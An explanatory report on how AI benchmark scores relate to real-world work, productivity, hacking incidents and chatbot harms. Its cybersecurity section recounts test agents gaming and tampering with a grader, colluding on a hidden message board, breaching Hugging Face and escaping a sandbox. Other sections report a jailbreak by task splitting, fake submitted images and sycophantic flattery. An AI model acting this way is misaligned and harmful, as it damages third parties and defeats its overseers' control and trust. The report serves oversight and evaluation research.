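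Scores on the public tasks have risen a lot since then. Mercor, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, lists five newer models with scores of 79% to 86%. On Mercor's extended version of GDPval, the same models score only 58% to 65%. Fable 5 ranks last on the public tasks but first on the extended ones. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.2, but this means little because four of the five models are within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may just be harder. Mercor would benefit if developers believed the first explanation, since it could sell them private tests.

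### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete an entire freelance project. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*). A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes the projects and how they are graded. The 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9. Human reviewers compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

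In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, Fable 5 completed 16.1%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. All three beat every model tested before them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models have since replaced them.

Part of the increase probably came from a better test setup. The Decoder describes a second agent that criticizes the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. US export controls interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, but its score would still be 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22.

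A success rate of 16% may not save a client any money. The projects were worth about $600 each on average. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every attempt, each acceptable project would cost about $930 in computing, and someone would still have to pick out the acceptable ones. The true cost could be much lower, because $150 is a maximum and the projects that agents can complete may be cheaper to attempt.

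The Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI could replace the human reviewers. 新智元 reports that automated reviewers that had worked on older models overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold, though they still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could catch this only by opening the 3D model itself.

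In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields from more than 250 professionals. They chose tasks that software can grade, which avoids the need for human reviewers. Most of the tasks require an agent to use desktop programs as well as write commands. The researchers would reject "design a game with monsters", which has no single right answer, but accept a request to reproduce a particular game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Choosing tasks this way makes the grading consistent but leaves out work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

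An agent gets no credit for a partly finished task. The best one, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of all tasks and 8.6% of the hardest group, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). Most other agents completed almost none of the hardest tasks. Yet Codex with GPT-5.5 scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent can do entirely through typed commands, according to Sun and colleagues.

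### Why the same models look so different

| Model | GDPval, public tasks | GDPval, extended | Berkeley test | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | – | 16.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | – | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 26.2% | 6.3% |

Opus 4.8's score on the public GDPval tasks is ten times its score on the Remote Labor Index. The scoring rules don't explain this gap well, since on both benchmarks a model succeeds if a person judges its work at least as good as a professional's. The rules matter more for the Berkeley test, where a nearly complete job can fail because of one check.

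Freelance projects are also longer than GDPval tasks. In coding, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern does not hold on the Remote Labor Index. So length alone probably isn't the main cause either.

The type of work is a more likely explanation. Much of the freelance work requires an agent to operate specialized design software and notice when a drawing or video looks wrong. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* similarly attributes the conflicting results to differences in the content and context of the tasks. A company that wants a market report written might therefore learn more from GDPval, and an animation studio more from the Remote Labor Index.

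Low scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same test. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mercor gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark. The accountants scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. This suggests that an ordinary professional might also fail many of the Berkeley tasks, where the standard comes from an expert's own finished project. It doesn't mean that Opus 5 could replace an accountant, because the accounting tasks were well defined.

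Employers can avoid some of these problems by testing models on their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular tasks at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They met about two-thirds of the grading criteria, so a person might still have to finish or correct many of the tasks.

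### Most occupations have no good benchmark

Even a perfect accounting benchmark is weak evidence of how well AI can do nursing. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, shows which American jobs existing benchmarks cover. It uses O*NET, a US government database that divides the workforce into 923 occupations and their work into 18,797 tasks. A language model matched the test items in 29 benchmarks to these tasks, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five items matched it.

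The benchmarks cover only 924 tasks, or 5% of the total, and these come from 208 of the 923 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks include tasks from 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 types of healthcare practitioner. Coverage is good for lawyers' work that AI might do, but very poor for similar work by legal secretaries and court clerks.

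Mercor has a commercial interest in finding such gaps. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company provides data and evaluations to leading AI developers and other companies. Both groups are natural customers for new benchmarks. The method also tends to make coverage look worse than it is. Mercor left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved and limited the number in each field, and it acknowledges that an incomplete list biases the estimate downwards. Many of the uncovered hours must also go to physical work, which a language model couldn't do anyway. However, another map, *AI Agents for Human Work*, also found a narrow focus, with agent benchmarks concentrated on programming while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

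Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) limited their benchmark, *GDPx*, to fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can put the best models to profitable use. The best model scores 12%. Their revenue forecast may be right, but someone who wants to predict national productivity also needs to know about the sectors they left out, such as government, insurance and real estate.

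### Average success and consistent success

A model can also do well on a job's individual steps and still fail the job. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when success had to be consistent across a whole group, the average fell to 86%.

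If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a model with a 97% success rate per step would complete 74% of such jobs (0.97¹⁰). With an 86% success rate, it would complete 22% (0.86¹⁰). The 86% is a rate for groups of questions, not single answers, so the 22% applies to a job in which each step is a small batch, such as reading several similar invoices.

Real jobs could go better than this. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so ordinary steps are probably easier. Errors also cluster. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a job with no images would avoid most of them. Agents can also fix some of their mistakes. If an agent with a 97% success rate per step caught and corrected half of its errors, it would complete 86% of ten-step jobs instead of 74%.

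The same arithmetic means that small gains in a high score can be very valuable. To complete 95% of ten-step jobs, a model needs a success rate of about 99.5% per step. Raising that rate from 97% to 99.5% would look minor on a leaderboard but would cut the share of failed jobs from 26% to 5%.

### Benchmark gains and business use

*The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that businesses' use of OpenAI's most advanced models grew faster in the types of department where GDPval scores had improved more. The correlation across 19 types of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

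This is better evidence than two lines that both rise over time, because it compares the size of the gains in different departments, but it is still weak. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.34 means that differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69 by the standard approximation, so there may be no relation. More use also doesn't necessarily mean more output.

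### Productivity statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Over roughly the same period, the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold. Barton calls it "a trillion-dollar paradox" that scores have risen so fast while productivity growth has been weak.

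The contrast is less puzzling if we look at the Remote Labor Index instead of GDPval. If agents fail at least five out of six freelance projects, we shouldn't expect them to transform the economy yet.

A considerable benefit could also be hard to see in national figures. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that make up 10% of working hours, and a fifth of the people who do those tasks use it. This would save 1% of all hours and raise output per hour by about 1%. Spread over three years, that gain would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. Growth might then be 2.1% instead of 1.8%, but nobody could observe what it would have been without AI.

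Several explanations for the weak growth are compatible with the 2.1% figure. They differ in what else they predict.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Firms that use AI heavily do better than similar firms, and national growth rises as more firms adopt it, even if models stop improving |
| Uncovered tasks | Gains appear in well-tested fields such as software, and models do badly when someone tests them on neglected jobs |
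| Bottlenecks | Workers finish tasks sooner, but their companies produce little more until they reorganize |
| Mismeasured output | People save time or get better services, but official output per hour does not show it |
| Effects too recent | Growth rises within a year or two, first in the industries that adopted the 2026 agents early |

There is good evidence that adoption is incomplete. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, but use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because organizations and regulations had to change.

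Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because gains also shrink among people who already use AI. The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from the developers on GitHub whose releases rose far less than their commits. Unreliable models create another bottleneck, because someone has to check every result when nobody knows which ones are wrong. But most of the direct evidence comes from software, and bottlenecks may be smaller in jobs where one person does all the work.

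Mercor's map shows that many tasks lack benchmarks, but it doesn't show that models are bad at those tasks. Sun and colleagues argue that a good benchmark tends to speed up progress in its field, because developers work on what they can measure. If so, AI progress in the occupations that benchmarks neglect should come later than it did in software, and new benchmarks for those occupations would give some warning of it.

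Mismeasurement seems the least convincing explanation on its own. It certainly happens. If a household gets free tax advice from a chatbot instead of paying an accountant, measured output can fall even though the household is no worse off. But a constant error doesn't affect the growth rate, so mismeasurement could hide faster growth only if the unmeasured benefit were growing quickly. Mismeasurement also can't explain why agents fail most freelance projects.

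The easiest explanation to test will be that the effects are too recent to show up in the statistics. The third-quarter figures end in September 2026, only a few months after agents reached 16% on the Remote Labor Index. If agents become widely used and much more reliable, and growth is still about 2% in late 2028, bottlenecks or mismeasurement will become more plausible explanations. Researchers could find out sooner from statistics for individual industries, especially if they compare firms that adopted the same agents at different times.

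## Cybersecurity: hacking scores and real intrusions

GDPval's high scores overstated how much paid work AI could complete. Hacking tests can mislead in the other direction, by failing to predict real harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hacking scores could show that such agents were able to attack a company, but could not predict whether they would do so.

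### From contests to simulated networks

Many hacking tests copy a contest called capture the flag. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, in a system with a security flaw, and a model earns a point by retrieving it. A computer can grade the result instantly, but the puzzles are narrow.

Other tests use flaws in real software. ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a long series of steps, such as getting into one machine and using it to reach others. They come closest to a real intrusion, although the testers still choose the target and tell the agent to attack it.

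Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents from the security firm Armadin beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, the firm considered those tests useless.

Simulated networks have lasted longer as tests. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains on those run by the UK's AI Security Institute in spring 2026, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute has since built new networks with stronger defences, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest one.

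Some tests also have an unknown maximum score. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using in July, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of these turned out to be impossible. If all 198 are impossible, the maximum score is 78%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need before release. It therefore tested them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

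METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

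The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks, and they soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without hacking the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the grader would also check how they got the flag, so hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool or tamper with the grader. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers.

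OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make that check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The test results alone would not have revealed the attack.

The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study, so they relied heavily on AI tools that often make mistakes. They also didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. OpenAI's own account is the most detailed on those subjects. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, then gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. It found no effect on its customers' data.

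OpenAI partly blames its training for the attack. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the run rewarded them for it. The agents also rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 tasks that no model had solved.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the suit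 singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the alert to the attack the next day and notified Hugging Face.

### What the scores left out

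California could be right that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, even though nobody could have forecast it from a capability score. The warning signs were in the records of the agents' activity. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance of that activity.

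A hacking score measures what a model can do when told to attack. Nobody told these agents to attack Hugging Face, so the risk depended on how likely they were to do it anyway. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT in normal use. This setup doesn't alter the underlying model, so a score for its maximum hacking ability would not reflect most of the difference.

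Even a very low propensity to attack can matter when there are 20,000 agents. If one agent in 1,000 would start an attack, about 20 of them would do so. If better instructions reduced the rate to one in 100,000, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one agent would.

That calculation wrongly treats the agents as independent. A hacking benchmark normally scores each agent's work separately, but these agents did things together that they could not have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also changed each other's behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognized it was not authorized to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

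Two models of similar size also seem to have behaved very differently. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The main model involved was an internal one that the investigators call highly persistent. This suggests a difference in propensity, but it could also reflect how many agents OpenAI ran on each model.

The damage also depended on containment. OpenAI has a system that monitors its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The same agents, with the same abilities and intentions, might then have harmed no one outside the company.

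A model doesn't need a leading score to cause this kind of trouble. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% in the official British and American assessment, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet in August K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but the goal was similar.

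METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These logs could help test whether models with higher scores misbehave more. Raw counts would not be enough, because a company that runs more agents or monitors them more closely will find more incidents.

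### Attacks that people direct

People have also used AI to break into computers, and in those cases a person chose the victims. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand payment. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

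Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions. The attackers got around Claude's safety training by splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless and pretending to work for a security firm. Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work, which made the campaign less effective.

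Claude's hacking scores can't explain why these customers attacked and others did not, since they all had access to the same models. The scores might help explain why the attackers chose Claude over something weaker, but price, familiarity and the ease of getting around its safeguards could matter just as much. The scores also don't explain the choice of victims, which depended on what the attackers wanted.

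The effect of access is harder to judge because the public record is uneven. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it can monitor the servers Claude runs on. Developers of open-weight models are much less able to restrict access or monitor use, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) points out. Known cases therefore probably underrepresent open models, and an increase in reports could mean better detection instead of more attacks. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that criminals and government-linked groups were already using AI in their operations, but nobody has a reliable count.

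Attacks seem to have become more ambitious as scores have risen. In 2025 people directed the operations, and a year later hundreds of agents carried out one that nobody had ordered. We would expect this if ability limits which attacks are possible, but two things rising over the same period is weak evidence that one caused the other, and the later attack also involved far more agents and fewer safeguards. Access, safeguards and the choices of people or agents explain the individual cases better than differences in scores do.

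### Cutting a hacking score from 90.5% to 81%

If scores are a poor guide to which attacks happen, it is also unclear how much lowering a score reduces harm. Moonshot provided an unusual test case in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both, but kept general coding tasks, before publishing the model for anyone to download.

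Moonshot measured the effect using an in-house test in which a model gets up to three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| K3 | 33.3% |

The first and third rows compare similar versions of the same model, with and without the material. Removing it clearly lowered the score but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

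How much the drop affects harm depends on how many exploits an attacker needs. Assume that the test scores carry over to real attacks and that failures are independent. If an attacker has found three flaws in a company's systems and needs only one exploit to work, the chance of success falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%. If the attacker needs five exploits to work in a row, it falls from 61% to 35%. The score doesn't measure which kind of attack is more common, so researchers who convert hacking scores into expected losses have to make assumptions about it.

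How much the removal matters also depends on what else an attacker could use. Moonshot says it aims not to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On its own test, the removal cut K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, which put it below a DeepSeek model that was already available. An attacker who can get the DeepSeek model may gain little from K3.1 Pro. Without the cut, K3.1 Pro would have ranked first among the open models in the table, so the cut could matter more than its size suggests.

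The UK institute's results weaken that argument. AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks and calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. If so, Moonshot did extend what attackers can do with a model they run themselves, even after the cut. The two tests' results may differ because writing one exploit and working through a whole network require different skills.

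A lower score at release may not last either. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and Moonshot's test doesn't measure how much work it would take to restore the lost ability. Removing the ability also hinders defenders, who need to find a flaw before they can fix it. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. The net effect on harm could therefore be smaller than you would expect from the drop in the score.

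### Advance notice

Hacking tests can still show that an ability exists, and this may be what defenders most need to know. If a model can write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws, organizations have a good reason to install security updates faster, even without a forecast of who will attack them.

The tests can also help predict when an ability will spread. In July 2026 the UK's AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the estimate implied an open model would match it between October and January. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and planned to publish the weights by early November. This is a good prediction, but it uses capability measurements to forecast another capability measurement, not the number of attacks. AISI values the gap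 as advance notice of when such abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections.

A low score is much less informative. In July, K3 was far behind the leading US models. Within three months, Moonshot raised its score on the in-house test from 33.3% to 81.0% by giving the same base model more training, even after removing the hacking material. A company that relaxed its security because of K3's July score would have had little time to reconsider.

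Testing also creates risks, so a model tested with fewer safeguards needs stronger containment than an ordinary product does. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all evaluations that let them use tools. OpenAI's new test of how often models attack infrastructure measures propensity more directly than ExploitGym does, but a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

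## Consumer chatbots: effects on users that capability scores do not cover

A model's tendencies can also harm people without any hacking. A chatbot can pass every capability test and still flatter its users or encourage a dangerous plan. In April 2025, OpenAI found that its other tests could also miss this behavior.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

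OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers that do well on several signals, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
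| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Experts trying the model | How it felt to use | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | – | None in the release process |

OpenAI's safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI didn't ask its expert testers to look for it. The testers felt vaguely uneasy about the model, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics. It later described this as the wrong decision.

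The user trial's failure is the most instructive because the trial involved real people using the model for their own purposes. It measured whether they approved of the answers, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, which were one of the trial's measures, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was better for users.

A week after the release, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that, in response to a later lawsuit about a user's delusions, OpenAI said it had improved ChatGPT's training to recognize distress. That change to the model doesn't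 show how OpenAI tests for the problem.

### What the states allege

Chatbot flattery that only annoys most people could be dangerous for someone who is delusional or suicidal. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

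The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025, that it was safe to combine the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. It also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with it. These are claims in a lawsuit, not a court's findings.

OpenAI told the eight states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system is perfect. It told Florida that it estimates users' ages and gives a more protective version to anyone whose age is uncertain, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that everything in the eight suits may predate that version.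 The states say it is far from clear that the current product is safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended.

The complaint also cites the Oxford trial of medical advice as evidence that AI misdiagnoses people, but many of the errors in that trial arose after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. It cites an MIT study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

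Individual cases can't show how common such conversations are. The complaint's closest evidence on this is a Florida Atlantic University survey. Of the teenagers who used AI chatbots, 13% reported exposure to suicidal messages and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. These figures count teenagers rather than conversations, cover chatbots in general, and depend on how the teenagers interpreted the questions.

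Even a tiny rate of harm would matter for a product this popular. If one user in 100,000 had a seriously harmful conversation in a given week, that would be 5,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million users in 2025. A company that tested a new model on 1,000 random users for a week would have a 1% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, it would need about 300,000 users, and someone would still have to recognize the harm in the records.

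### One ability, two very different effects

Persuasion is a useful test of how much the setting matters because researchers have measured it both in paid conversations about politics and in more ordinary use.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Paid participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The models moved opinion by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, including four world champions, and 6.9 for professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised donations by 21 pence, while canvassers raised them by less than 7.

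The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

These results apply to people who have agreed to a long conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that had to fit its arguments into users' other conversations. They built the chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the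 subject fitted naturally. Two other groups used the normal version, and one of these finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21. The 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

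In a separate experiment, the two models that ran the chatbot moved opinion much more, by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one open conversation. But in the covert group, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Among people who heard the argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212, and came in the middle of conversations about something else. Timing may also have contributed, because people in the open group answered immediately after their conversation, while those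 in the covert group may have last heard the argument weeks earlier.

The experiment could make covert persuasion look too weak, because Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be subtle and didn't train the models to be more persuasive. But they also chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which could make it look too strong. Chatbots probably have fewer opportunities to persuade people in normal use. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

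A forecast of a secretly biased chatbot's effect based on the results of Hackenburg and colleagues would therefore probably be much too high. The results may be a much better guide to fundraising or fraud, where the persuader's whole aim is to get someone into a long conversation.

Users' reactions also affect how long a harmful behaviour lasts. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, so a company has a commercial reason to avoid this behaviour. Companies have less commercial reason to avoid flattery because users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, at least in a short trial.

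### ImpactBench

Developers can test for behaviour that might cause rare harms rather than wait for those harms to appear. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) does this with 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks, some adapted from earlier work and some submitted by experts. Of these criteria, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery.

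An AI model wrote three scenarios for each criterion, all with a teenage and an adult version. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the chatbot to choose. A second model plays the learner for up to six turns, pressing for a direct answer and mentioning that the deadline is close. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the chatbot still invited the learner to weigh the options. Ten chatbots went through all 4,854 scenarios, producing 48,540 conversations.

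The chatbots showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Their scores varied much more for avoiding harm (29.8% to 68.4%) than for being helpful (59.2% to 75.1%).

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared the chatbots' ranking on each benchmark with their ranking on all the others to test whether good behaviour carries over between topics.

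| | Lowest rank correlation | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing helpful behaviour | −0.57 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A chatbot that behaves well on one topic therefore usually behaves well on others, but a buyer with a particular use in mind could still choose badly. GLM-5.2 came ninth overall for helpful behaviour but first on a benchmark of support for creative work. The correlation of −0.57 is for financial advice, where Gemma 4 31B scored 63.0% and the overall leader, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 53.7%. This reversal may well be due to chance, because the two scores differ by only five conversations out of 54, and with ten chatbots a correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be statistically significant.

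The overall ranking may also be biased, because the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten chatbots under test, and AI judges sometimes favour answers like their own. Luna came second on both measures, just behind Terra, a related model. A judge from another company would be a useful check. On a small sample, Luna agreed with the majority of human experts 83.3% of the time. The experts often disagreed with each other, especially about whether a chatbot was teaching or just doing the work for the user.

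This check tests whether the judge can recognize a behaviour, not whether the behaviour affects anyone. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only stand-ins for human impact. A chatbot that passes the tests of supporting independence may not make its users more independent. Many of the criteria draw on earlier research about harms and benefits, but ImpactBench doesn't compare its scores with what happened to real users.

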